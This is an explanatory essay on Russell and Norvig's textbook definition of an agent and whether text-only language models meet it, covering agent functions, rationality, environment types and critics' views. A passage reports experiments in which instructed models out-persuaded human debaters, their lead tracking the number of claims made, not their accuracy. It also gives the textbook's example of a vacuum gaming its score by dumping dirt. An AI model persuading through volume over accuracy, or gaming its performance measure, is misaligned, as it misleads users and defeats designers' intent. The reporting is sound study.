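# Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, and whether language models meet it

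## What do Russell and Norvig mean by an agent?

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is a university textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first published in 1995 and now in its fourth edition. Its second chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The book uses this definition throughout. In the preface to the second edition, Russell and Norvig describe AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. They also report that more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition, so many people who build AI systems probably first met the word in this sense.

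Companies now sell language models, which are programs that produce text, as "agents". Russell and Norvig's definition of the term requires less than most readers expect.

### The parts of the definition

The third edition's *Intelligent Agents* chapter gives three examples. A human has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a vocal tract for actuators. A robot might have cameras and infrared range finders for sensors, and motors for actuators. A software agent receives input such as file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files and sending packets.

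An agent's environment is the part of the world outside it that affects what it perceives and that its actions affect. In principle this could be the rest of the universe, but in practice, according to *Intelligent Agents*, a set of reading notes on the fourth edition, it is only the part whose state the designer cares about. A sensor is any channel through which the environment affects the agent, and an actuator is any channel through which the agent affects the environment. Neither has to be a piece of machinery.

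A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and the percept sequence is the complete history of its percepts. An action is what the agent does through its actuators at a given step. For a chess program, the percept could be the opponent's latest move, the percept sequence would be all the opponent's moves so far, and the action would be the program's reply.

The definition requires nothing else, so an agent need not want, understand or learn anything, or have a body, and it can behave stupidly. The phrase "can be viewed as" loosens the definition further. Russell and Norvig add that they mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They are willing to view even a pocket calculator as an agent, though they doubt that doing so helps.

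### From percepts to actions

Once percepts and actions are fixed, a single mathematical object describes everything the agent does. Write P for the set of possible percepts, P∗ for the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A for the set of actions. The agent function is then a mapping

f : P∗ → A

which is how Andrea Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, writes it. For each history of percepts, f gives one action. The choice may depend on everything the agent has perceived so far, and it may not depend on anything it has not perceived.

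In principle, an experimenter could discover f from outside by giving the agent every possible percept sequence and recording what it does. If the agent chooses partly at random, Russell and Norvig note, the experimenter would have to try each sequence many times to estimate the probability of each action.

Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step the robot perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to go to the other square. Part of the table for that agent function looks like this:

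| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| (A, dirty) | Suck |
| (B, dirty) | Suck |
| (A, clean) | Move right |
| (B, clean) | Move left |
| (A, dirty), (A, clean) | Move right |
| (A, clean), (A, clean) | Move right |

The table grows quickly. There are 4 sequences of one percept, 4 × 4 = 16 of two and 64 of three, so a robot that runs for at most three steps needs 84 rows. In general, an agent that will receive T percepts in its lifetime needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ rows, where |P| is the number of possible percepts.

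The robot can never reach most of those 84 rows. For example, it can't reach the row for (A, clean) followed by (A, clean), because it responds to the first percept by moving right, so its second percept has to come from B. If clean squares stay clean and the suction always works, each of the world's eight possible starting states (two positions for the robot, and each square either clean or dirty) leads to exactly one history, and a count by hand gives 18 reachable rows. The agent function still has a row for every sequence. Which rows can be reached depends on the environment and on the agent's earlier actions.

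A program that produces the same behaviour takes three lines:

- if the square is dirty, suck;
- otherwise, if the square is A, move right;
- otherwise, move left.

Russell and Norvig call this the agent program, and they are careful to distinguish it from the agent function, which is an abstract description of behaviour. The program runs on a physical machine. The function takes the entire percept history as input, but the program receives only the current percept, because the environment supplies nothing else. If the right action depends on earlier percepts, the program has to store them. The three-line program doesn't need to, because its choice depends only on the present square.

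Different programs can implement the same function. The crudest stores the full table, adds each new percept to a list and looks the list up in the table. This works in principle, but the table would be impossibly large for any task of interest. An hour of driving with one camera (30 frames a second, 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits of colour each) would need a table with so many rows that the number is a one followed by some 250 billion zeros. Chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Russell and Norvig see the task of AI as producing the behaviour such a table would give with a smallish program. They compare this to how a five-line calculator program replaced the printed tables of square roots that engineers once used.

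A program also needs something to run on. The architecture, in their vocabulary, is the computing device together with its physical sensors and actuators. It delivers percepts to the program, runs the program and passes the program's choices to the actuators. Hence the formula

agent = architecture + program

The program and the machine have to match, since a program that outputs "walk" is of little use on a machine without legs. By this formula, the program is only part of the agent.

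### What makes an agent a good one

To distinguish good ways of filling in the table from bad ones, Russell and Norvig use a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment passes through while the agent acts. Someone outside the agent, usually the designer, sets this measure. It scores states of the environment because an agent graded on its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

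It is easy to choose a bad performance measure. If the vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it sucks up, its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. A better measure awards one point per clean square per time step. Russell and Norvig advise basing the measure on what one wants to be true of the environment, rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

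Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for every possible percept sequence, selects the action expected to maximize its performance measure, given the evidence in that sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge. The performance measure, built-in knowledge, available actions and percepts to date therefore determine what is rational at a given moment.

A rational agent can become irrational if any of these changes. Suppose the robot runs for 1,000 steps, earns one point per clean square per step, and starts in A with both squares dirty. It sucks, moves right and sucks again, so both squares are clean from the third step onwards. Counting after each step, it earns 1 + 1 + (2 × 998) = 1,998 points, and no other agent could do better from that start. If the robot also loses one point for every move, it scores only 1,000, because it keeps moving between the clean squares and makes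 998 moves in all. A robot that stopped after the third step would score 1,997.

The better robot cannot run on the three-line program, though, because the right response to (A, clean) depends on what it perceived earlier. It should go and look at B if (A, clean) is its first percept, but stay put if it has already found B clean. This is why the agent function has to take the whole percept sequence as its input.

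Rationality depends on expected results, which may differ from actual ones. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who checks for traffic, crosses the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His decision to cross was still rational. Rationality also includes gathering information. A man who crosses without looking acts irrationally, even though his percepts include no truck, because he could have looked first and doing so would have raised his expected score.

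Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. Their example is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the way to the nest, the beetle continues and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. Evolution built an assumption into the beetle's behavior, and the beetle can't notice when that assumption fails. This sense of "autonomy" is narrower than the everyday one, in which a machine is autonomous when no human is steering it.

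Russell and Norvig recommend that a designer start by describing the agent's task under four headings: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS). Their main example is an automated taxi. Its performance measure includes safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips as well as profit. Some of these aims conflict, most obviously speed and safety, so the measure has to specify how to balance them. The taxi's environment consists of roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. Its actuators are the steering, accelerator, brake, signals, horn and a display. Its sensors include cameras, sonar, a speedometer, GPS and a keyboard for the passenger to enter a destination.

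### Kinds of agent and kinds of environment

The chapter goes on to sort agent programs by what goes on inside them. The taxi serves for all of these:

- A simple reflex agent acts on the current percept alone, as when the taxi brakes because the brake lights ahead have come on.
- A model-based agent keeps an internal record of what it cannot see at the moment, such as the position of a car that has passed behind a truck.
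- A goal-based agent has a description of a desirable situation, such as being at the passenger's destination, and works out which actions lead there.
- A utility-based agent assigns a number to each outcome, so that it can weigh a quick trip against a safe one, and picks the action with the highest expected number.
- A learning agent modifies its own parts in response to feedback, for instance by driving more gently after shaken passengers have stopped leaving tips.

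Learning can be added to any of the other designs. Every agent on the list, including the reflex agent, fully meets the definition, so planning and goals distinguish some agents from others but aren't required for something to be an agent.

How much of this machinery an agent needs depends on its environment. An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action at each moment. Otherwise it is partially observable, as it is for a taxi, which can't perceive what other drivers are thinking. If the vacuum robot has a dirt sensor but no location sensor, a reflex program must always go left or always go right when the square is clean. If it starts at the wrong end, it bumps against the edge forever. If it tosses a coin each time instead, it reaches the other square in two steps on average. This is one of the few cases in which acting at random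 helps an agent that is alone in its environment.

A task is episodic if it divides into separate rounds, each with one percept and one action, and no round depends on actions taken in earlier ones. Spotting defective parts on an assembly line is the standard example. In a sequential task, such as chess, a decision now can affect every later decision. The classification can depend on how one describes the task. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the job is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, but sequential if the job includes ordering tests and following the patient through treatment.

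Lastly, an environment is dynamic if it can change while the agent deliberates, and static otherwise. A crossword puzzle is static, while traffic is dynamic. An agent still deliberating in traffic has in effect decided to do nothing.

### The wording from 1995 to the fourth edition

The definition has barely changed in a quarter of a century. In *Intelligent Agents*, from the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) wrote that an agent acts through "effectors"; by the third edition they had changed the word to "actuators" and kept the rest of the sentence. The examples became more concrete. The software agent of 1995 had encoded bit strings as its percepts and actions, while the later text lists files and packets. The four headings for describing an agent also changed. In 1995 they were percepts, actions, goals and environment (PAGE), and Russell and Norvig warned in a footnote that the goals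 need not be represented inside the agent, since they only described the measure by which others would judge it. They later renamed that heading "performance measure", which removed the temptation to look for goals inside the agent.

The fourth edition keeps the sentence with "actuators". The reading notes quote it from page 54, and *Agents*, a lecture page that draws on the same edition, has identical wording. Two nearby sentences changed. A percept used to be defined as the agent's perceptual input at a given instant, and is now "the content an agent's sensors are perceiving". The text also now explicitly allows the choice of action to depend on built-in knowledge as well as the percept sequence, which was already implicit in the definition of rationality.

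Pearson published this fourth edition, Russell and Norvig (2020), *Artificial Intelligence*, on April 28, 2020. It had listed no fifth edition by July 2026, when it still offered the fourth on its page for the electronic version, Russell and Norvig (2021), *Artificial Intelligence*.

Chapter 1 gives a more demanding account of agents than chapter 2. In the second edition it begins, much as chapter 2 does, with the idea that an agent is just something that acts (the word comes from the Latin for "to do"). But Russell and Norvig then add that people expect more of computer agents than of mere "programs". Computer agents should operate under autonomous control, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change and be capable of taking on another's goals. This list dates from the second edition or earlier. A later version, recorded in a student's notes on the chapter, *Introduction*,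 ends instead with the expectation that computer agents "create and pursue goals". This change is larger than it looks, because creating goals suggests much more independence than taking on another's, which is what a good assistant does.

Only one item on the list, perceiving the environment, is also in the chapter 2 definition. Autonomy and adaptation appear in chapter 2, but as things a *rational* agent should have. Persistence is neither in the definition nor among those requirements for rational agents. Russell and Norvig introduce the list as a set of expectations, with "such as", and never say how many items a system may lack. So a program could meet almost none of these expectations and still be an agent by the definition. People who disagree about whether a program is "really" an agent may just be relying on different chapters.

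### How a language model produces text

In the global printing of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig discuss language models in section 24.1, under natural language processing, far from the chapter on agents. They cover the transformer, the type of neural network that most current language models use, in section 25.4.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and the like. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The context is all the tokens the model has as input when it produces the next one. In a chat service, the context usually holds some instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far and any part of the reply already produced. Its maximum length varies from model to model.

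The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given the context "The robot sucked up the", for example, it might give "dirt" a probability of 0.7, "dust" 0.2, and all other tokens a combined 0.1 (these figures are invented). The model's computation stops there, and separate software picks one token. This step is called sampling, and it is usually a random draw in which more probable tokens are more likely to be picked. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely one. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the context, and the model computes new probabilities. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit.

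In symbols, if c is the context at the start and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens of the reply, then the probability of the whole reply is

p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

when the software samples from the model's probabilities as they stand. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, including those that the model has just helped to produce.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, often many billions of numbers that determine what the network computes from a given input. Training sets the weights in stages. In the first and longest stage, a training program runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later stages adjust them again, for example to make the model more likely to produce replies that human raters prefer.

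After that the weights normally stay fixed. Using the model does not change them, so the same context yields the same probabilities, apart from tiny numerical differences, however many conversations the model has had. A chatbot can refer back to something the user wrote ten minutes ago because the chat software puts the earlier messages into the context again. Without those messages, the model has no record of the conversation.

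## Does a language model that only reads and writes text have sensors and actuators?

A text-only language model has sensors and actuators, judging by Russell and Norvig's own examples. Since 1995, their textbook's examples of agents have included programs that take in only text and produce only text for someone to read. Some researchers deny that such a model can perceive or act, mostly because they think of an environment more narrowly than the textbook does or expect sensors and actuators to be parts of a body.

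### Programs that read typing and write to a screen

In the third edition's *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig list keystrokes first among a software agent's inputs and displaying something on a screen first among its actions. A chatbot easily fits this description. The user's keystrokes travel as network packets to a data centre, where software turns them into tokens for the model, and the reply travels back as packets and appears on the user's screen.

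The book's closest example to a chatbot is an interactive English tutor. Its sensor is a keyboard, and its actuator is a display that shows exercises, suggestions and corrections. Its environment is the students and a testing agency, and its performance measure is a student's score on a test. The first edition's *Intelligent Agents* listed percepts instead of sensors, and gave the tutor's as "typed words". Russell and Norvig don't regard this environment as easy. They classify it the same way as the taxi's, except that it is discrete, because the tutor handles separate characters rather than smoothly changing speeds and positions.

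Russell and Norvig also list a medical diagnosis system that has only a keyboard and a display. Someone types in symptoms, findings and the patient's answers, and the program displays questions, tests, diagnoses, treatments and referrals. It can't touch the patient, so the hospital staff have to carry out its recommendations. Russell and Norvig count the staff as part of the environment, along with the patient and the hospital. Although the program only displays text, its performance measure is a healthy patient at reduced cost.

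Russell and Norvig expected some readers to object that a keyboard and a screen are "not a real environment". They answer that the complexity of the relationship between the agent's behaviour, the percepts it receives and the performance measure matters more than whether the environment is real or artificial. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in a real factory, but the lighting never changes, only parts of a known kind come down the belt, and the robot can only accept or reject them. A program that flies a simulated Boeing 747 has a much harder job, even though its environment is artificial.

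In 1995, Russell and Norvig called the Turing Test the most famous artificial environment. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. They wrote that real and artificial agents are on an equal footing there, and that it is very difficult for software to do as well as a human. So they already counted conversation by text as an environment.

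It hardly matters that the keyboard belongs to the user's laptop and not to the model, because any channel from the environment counts as a sensor under the textbook's definition. The taxi's program doesn't own the taxi's cameras either. The keyboard's ownership matters more when deciding which part of the system is the agent, the network alone or the network together with the software and machines around it.

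### An agent with no sensors at all

Having only typed text as input should not disqualify a language model as an agent, since Russell and Norvig allow for agents with no sensors at all. They call such an agent's environment "unobservable" and point out that the agent may still be able to achieve its goals, sometimes with certainty.

For example, the vacuum cleaner can have its dirt and location sensors removed and carry out a fixed plan: Right, Suck, Left, Suck. There are eight possible starting states, as before.

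1. After Right, the robot is in B, because if it was already there it simply stayed put. Four states remain possible.
2. After Suck, B is clean, which leaves two states (A clean or A dirty).
3. After Left, the robot is in A. There are still two possible states.
4. After Suck, A is clean as well, and only one state is left.

Both squares are certain to be clean even though the robot has perceived nothing. The plan depends entirely on the built-in knowledge that suction never fails and clean squares stay clean.

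This robot can fit the agent function if we give it the same blank percept at every step. Its percept history is then a count of steps, and the relevant part of the table has four rows: one blank leads to Right, two to Suck, three to Left and four to Suck.

Russell and Norvig seem to treat a robot without sensors as a limiting case of an agent, although strictly it does not meet a definition that includes perceiving through sensors. In 1995 they called a clock a "degenerate agent" because its percept sequence is empty. A text-only model is far from that limit, because every user message gives it some information about its environment.

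### One token, one reply, one conversation

How a chatbot fits the definition depends on what counts as one step. The table lists three possibilities, with example performance measures.

| Time scale | Percept | Action | Environment | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The whole context so far | One more token | The software that adds the token to the context, and the user beyond it | The probability the model gave to the token that really came next |
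| One reply | The whole context when the reply begins | The finished reply | The person who reads it | A rater's score for the reply |
| One conversation | Each new message from the user | Each reply | The user and the user's affairs | A student's test score, or whether the user's problem went away |

Each token a model outputs immediately becomes part of its input, sometimes before the user has seen it. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare the model to a person who cannot distinguish their own actions from outside influences, as in the psychiatric condition called delusion of control. Chat services reduce the problem by marking which text came from the user and which from the model.

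The model's own tokens are probably better described as memory than as percepts. The 1995 chapter contains a skeleton program, shared by all the book's agents, that on each round stores the new percept in memory, chooses an action, and then stores the action it took. Adding a token to the context performs the last step. A chatbot needs such a record more than the vacuum robot does. The robot's rule is fixed, so anyone who has its percepts can work out what it did. A chatbot's software usually draws tokens at random, so the same question could have led to "yes" or "no", and only the context records which one the chatbot gave.

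Russell and Norvig say a performance measure should score states of the environment. In the first stage of training, a language model is scored on each token it predicts, but its guess has no effect on the text that follows, so it has barely any environment to change. Their definition therefore fits a model in use better than it fits the same model early in training.

At the scale of one reply, the difficulty is that the chat software resends the history with every call. Suppose each user message is 50 tokens long and each reply is 200. By the tenth message, the context holds 10 × 50 + 9 × 200 = 2,300 tokens, of which only 50 are new. Over the ten rounds, the model receives 11,750 input tokens, although the user typed only 500.

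In the textbook's scheme, the agent program stores earlier percepts. With a chat model, the chat software stores them instead. One can describe the model alone as a reflex agent whose percept includes a transcript, or the model and the chat software together as an agent with a memory, and predict the same replies either way.

In a long conversation, old text eventually drops out of the context. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and messages of the same lengths, the conversation fills the context after four rounds. The user's fifth message would bring the total to 1,050 tokens, so the software has to cut something, and the simplest choice is the user's first message. If that message mentioned a nut allergy, the model may now recommend a walnut cake. Current models have far longer contexts, and some services summarize old text instead of deleting it, but any fixed limit eventually causes this problem.

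The chatbot still has an agent function after the software deletes part of a conversation. The function has the same entry for any two conversations that differ only in the deleted part. The three-line vacuum program ignores even more of its past. However, the chatbot may no longer be rational, since a rational agent would have used the information about the allergy.

A text-only model also has no direct access to time. Unless the software adds a date to the context, the model can't distinguish a reply sent after a week from one sent after ten seconds. The environment is dynamic, and the model can't perceive how much it has changed.

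A chatbot can be an agent on Russell and Norvig's definition even if it only responds when someone prompts it, though people sometimes say otherwise. The basic programs in their chapter also run once for each new percept and return one action each time. The vacuum robot seems more active than a chatbot only because it receives a percept at every step, whether or not anyone is there.

### The size of the table

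The agent function of even a small language model is enormous. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of exactly 1,000 tokens. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁴·⁶⁹⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Counting shorter contexts increases the total by only about one part in 50,000. The table for chess has at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows. Each row of the language model's table holds one token if the software always picks the most probable token, or 50,000 probabilities if it draws at random.

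The network computes probabilities for every one of these inputs, even though nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will ever type. A model can do this with 10¹⁰ weights. Most people would hardly call that a smallish program, but it is far smaller than the table.

Text is still a narrow channel compared with a camera. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 15.6 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry at most about 15,600 bits. A single frame from the taxi's camera holds 640 × 480 × 24 bits, or about 7.4 million, roughly 470 times as many. These figures measure capacity, not usefulness, since a doctor can learn more from one typed sentence than from a photograph. But the narrow channel explains why a text-only model can observe so little of its environment.

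### Does perceiving or acting require a tool?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, apply Russell and Norvig's definition to language models and reach a different answer. They define tools as outside programs that a model uses by writing calls to them. Perception tools collect information from the environment, such as the current time. Action tools change the environment, for example by posting to a website. Computation tools, such as calculators, only compute a result.

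The survey interprets the definition to mean that agents are programs that use perception or action tools, so models that use only computation tools "arguably" don't qualify. It also describes models without tools as "fundamentally unable to perceive and act in the world around them". If that is right, a text-only model is not an agent either.

Wang and colleagues have a real limitation in mind. If someone asks a text-only model whether it is raining in Leeds, the model can use only its training and what the user has typed. But Russell and Norvig's English tutor couldn't answer that question either. In the textbook's vocabulary, both have a partially observable environment, which is different from having no sensors. Wang and colleagues' conclusion follows only if the user is not part of the environment, but Russell and Norvig explicitly include the students in the tutor's environment.

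Two other details of their argument are hard to reconcile with the definition. They write that agents use perception tools *or* action tools, while the definition requires both perceiving and acting. They also describe tools as external to the model and part of its environment. A calculator is then part of the environment, and its answer looks like a percept, yet they say that a model with only a calculator does not interact with its environment. The passage is a short, hedged aside in a survey with other aims, so readers probably shouldn't rely on it too much. It is still useful because it openly states an assumption many people make when they reserve the word "agent" for models with tools.

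### Does it require a body?

Barandiaran and Almendros object for a different reason in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They argue that ChatGPT has no sensors that register changes in its physical environment, and no motor actuators that alter its relation to that environment and so change what it senses. They draw on a tradition in cognitive science that explains the mind by the activity of living bodies, and they add that the lack of a body is neither new nor unique to language models.

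The answer depends largely on what "physical" means. In the 2023 paper "Is ChatGPT Really Disembodied?", Simon McGregor distinguishes having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting physically with some part of the universe. Kulveit and colleagues adopt his distinction and conclude that language models are embodied in the sense of being physically situated. This is easy to accept, because pressing a key changes voltages in a machine, those changes reach the processors that run the model, and the result lights up pixels that a person sees.

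McGregor's distinction shows that "ChatGPT has no body" and "ChatGPT has no physical contact with anything" are separate claims, and only the second would keep a chatbot from having sensors and actuators in the textbook's sense. This removes an objection, but it doesn't establish much by itself. A stone also interacts physically with its surroundings, so being physically situated can't be enough for perceiving or acting.

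Work in robotics gives some support to treating words as actions. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that choosing an action in physical space is not different in principle from choosing one in a more abstract space such as language. They don't conclude that chatbots are embodied. They think even having a body and moving it is not enough for embodiment, because an embodied system has to keep renegotiating the function, design and integrity of its own body. A robot vacuum cleaner would presumably fail that standard too, yet it clearly meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent.

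In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Murray Shanahan treats text-only chatbots as disembodied and warns that talking about consciousness in a disembodied setting takes the concept very far from its original context. He still calls the simplest of these systems "conversational agents". This is consistent, because Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent doesn't mention bodies, even though having a body may matter a great deal for consciousness or for agency in a philosopher's sense.

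### Acting through people

Kulveit and colleagues head one of their sections "What is an LLM's actuator?" They write from the standpoint of active inference, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science. According to this theory, a living system constantly tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses. It can do so by changing its predictions or by changing the world. Some proponents of the theory say that language models are different because they are passive. Kulveit and colleagues think that the difference is one of degree, and they list four routes by which a model's output affects the world:

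- people publish text from the model on web pages;
- users ask for plans and then carry them out;
- other software takes the text as its input;
- people come to think differently about something after reading what the model wrote.

They call every token in a conversation a "micro-action". Of the four routes, the one through other software goes beyond a text-only model and belongs with tool calls. The other three routes pass through a person.

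They also concede that the model mostly doesn't perceive the results of its actions, so the loop from action back to perception is open or at best slow. They count the text in its training data as a language model's main source of perception, and developers train a new model perhaps once a year. To be perceived, an effect on the world would have to appear in new text on the internet and then in a later model's training data.

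In Russell and Norvig's terms, it is more natural to treat what a model learned in training as built-in knowledge and the context as what it perceives. The loop is then much faster. The user reads the reply and types something back, so the result of the model's action is part of its next percept within seconds. This meets the feedback condition (that a system's outputs affect what it later takes in), at least when the user replies.

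In their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth count a system as an agent even if people relay its perceptions and actions. The section *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and includes keyboard commands and web requests among the observations it can receive. They call an agent semi-autonomous if it has a human in the loop, "who may provide perceptual information and carry out the task". Their examples of agents range from a thermostat to society, and include a diagnostic advising system whose perceptions and actions are "mediated by human beings".

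Suppose a user types that the kitchen tap drips even when it is fully closed. The chatbot replies that the washer is probably worn and explains how to shut off the water and fit a new one. The user does this and reports that the tap still drips, so the chatbot suggests checking the valve seat. On Poole and Mackworth's account, the user has served as the sensors and actuators of an agent whose task is to stop the drip.

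Judging by how they handle the diagnosis system, Russell and Norvig would probably treat the screen as the actuator and the user, like the tap, as part of the environment. Both divisions satisfy the definition and describe the same events, but they direct attention to different risks. A user may misdescribe the tap, ignore the advice or fit the washer upside down. These are hardware faults if the user is the actuator, but the ordinary unpredictability of another agent if the user is part of the environment. Treating the user as part of the environment seems better for most conversations, because people who use chatbots have purposes of their own and can refuse.

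### Evidence that the text changes its readers

How much this matters depends on how much text on a screen affects people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that measured this effect, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to chat by text with a human persuader, a language model that tried to persuade them, or a language model that kept to a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the proposal again.

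The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. They ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did paid research in advance and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows, in percentage points, the shift each group produced relative to the neutral chat and the model's lead over that group.

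| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | The model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The two columns add up to an effect of about 13 points from the models themselves. The comparison group also chatted with a model, so this shift must come from what the text was about and not just from using a chatbot.

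In one experiment that bears directly on the idea of text as an actuator, the researchers limited how much and how quickly the model could write. Without the limit, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the model did no better than debaters who had trained against it (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The model's advantage thus seems to depend on how much it can write in a conversation.

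The fourth experiment measured what people did instead of what they said they believed. Participants received a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The model relied on the participants to move the money, much as the system in Russell and Norvig's diagnosis example relies on hospital staff to carry out the treatment.

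These conversations also fit the textbook's scheme. The researchers set a performance measure based on a state of the environment, the participant's final rating or donation. The participant gave that rating or donation after the conversation ended, so it could not be among the model's percepts. Similarly, the English tutor cannot perceive its students' test results if they take the test after the last lesson.

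Leaflets also persuade people without being agents, but a leaflet has no percepts, while the model receives each message before it produces the next one. Hackenburg and colleagues did not include a condition in which the model sent the same text whatever the participant wrote, so we can't tell from their results how much of its success depended on reading the replies. Their participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the most that anyone could give away was £1.

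Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

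## If a chatbot counts as an agent, does every program?

Nearly every program is an agent if any input counts as a percept and any output as an action. Franklin and Graesser raised this objection in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), a year after Russell and Norvig's textbook appeared. They pointed out that if the environment is whatever provides a program's input and receives its output, the definition does not distinguish agents from programs. Calling a chatbot an agent would then mean little more than that it has an input and an output.

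Russell and Norvig concede most of this and don't seem troubled by it. Other researchers have tried to fix the definition by adding requirements. These exclude some of the unwanted cases, but they also exclude systems the textbook treats as ordinary agents, or make the answer depend on something other than the system itself.

### Calculators, clocks and the wind

Russell and Norvig supply some of the most awkward cases themselves. One is a calculator that receives the keystrokes "2 + 2 =" and performs the action of displaying "4". The first edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* works through a calculator's square-root function. The percepts are the keystrokes for a positive number x, and the right action is to display a positive number z whose square equals x to about 15 decimal places. A short program can do this by Newton's method, starting with z = 1 and repeatedly replacing z with z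 − (z² − x)/(2z). For x = 2, the guesses begin 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142.

The same chapter describes a clock that moves its hands correctly whatever happens around it. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the right action would be for the clock to turn itself back six hours. Russell and Norvig remark that nobody gets upset with a clock for failing to do so, because it is acting rationally given that it can't perceive the journey.

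Poole and Mackworth define an agent even more broadly. In *Agents*, a section from an earlier edition of their textbook, an agent is anything that acts in an environment, and their examples include the wind, gravity and a lamp. They don't require an agent to perceive, so gravity qualifies more easily under their definition than under Russell and Norvig's.

Poole and Mackworth then divide agents by whether they have preferences. Purposive agents prefer some states of the world to others and act to bring those states about. They call everything else "nature". A thermostat has a built-in preference for a pleasant room temperature, though it arguably doesn't know this. But they also treat whether something is purposive as a modelling assumption, and would model a dog as purposive for some applications and non-purposive for others.

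### A tool for analysing systems

Russell and Norvig reply that the notion of an agent is only a tool for analysing systems, so what matters is whether describing the calculator as an agent helps anyone predict or design it. That description hardly helps, since anyone who knows arithmetic can already predict every answer.

The description helps more with a chatbot. If it recommends a walnut cake to a user with a nut allergy, asking what it perceived quickly leads to the message that the software deleted. In the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig say that all engineering can be seen as designing things that interact with the world. They place AI at the end of that range where the things have significant computational resources and the task requires nontrivial decisions. That end clearly includes language models and excludes pocket calculators.

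This is a good answer for an engineer, but it is less useful to someone who needs a yes or no, because how much a description helps depends on who is using it and why.

### When something has to be treated as an agent

Russell and Norvig give a stricter test when they discuss environments with more than one agent. They note that they have explained when something *may* be viewed as an agent but not when it *must* be. Their example is a taxi that shares the road with another vehicle. The taxi's program could treat the other vehicle as an object that obeys the laws of physics. It has to treat the vehicle as an agent if the vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximizing a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does.

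A chess opponent clearly counts as an agent, because its score goes up when the other player's goes down. Russell and Norvig classify medical diagnosis as a single-agent task because modelling the disease as an agent isn't useful, although they add that uncooperative patients and sceptical staff could make it a multi-agent task.

By this test, we may have to treat a language model as an agent in one task but not in another. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to shift people's opinions, the best short prediction of its next message was that it would say whatever was likely to move the person's rating. A participant who took the messages for neutral information would have misread them. But when a model translates a letter, the reader can treat the model much like a dictionary.

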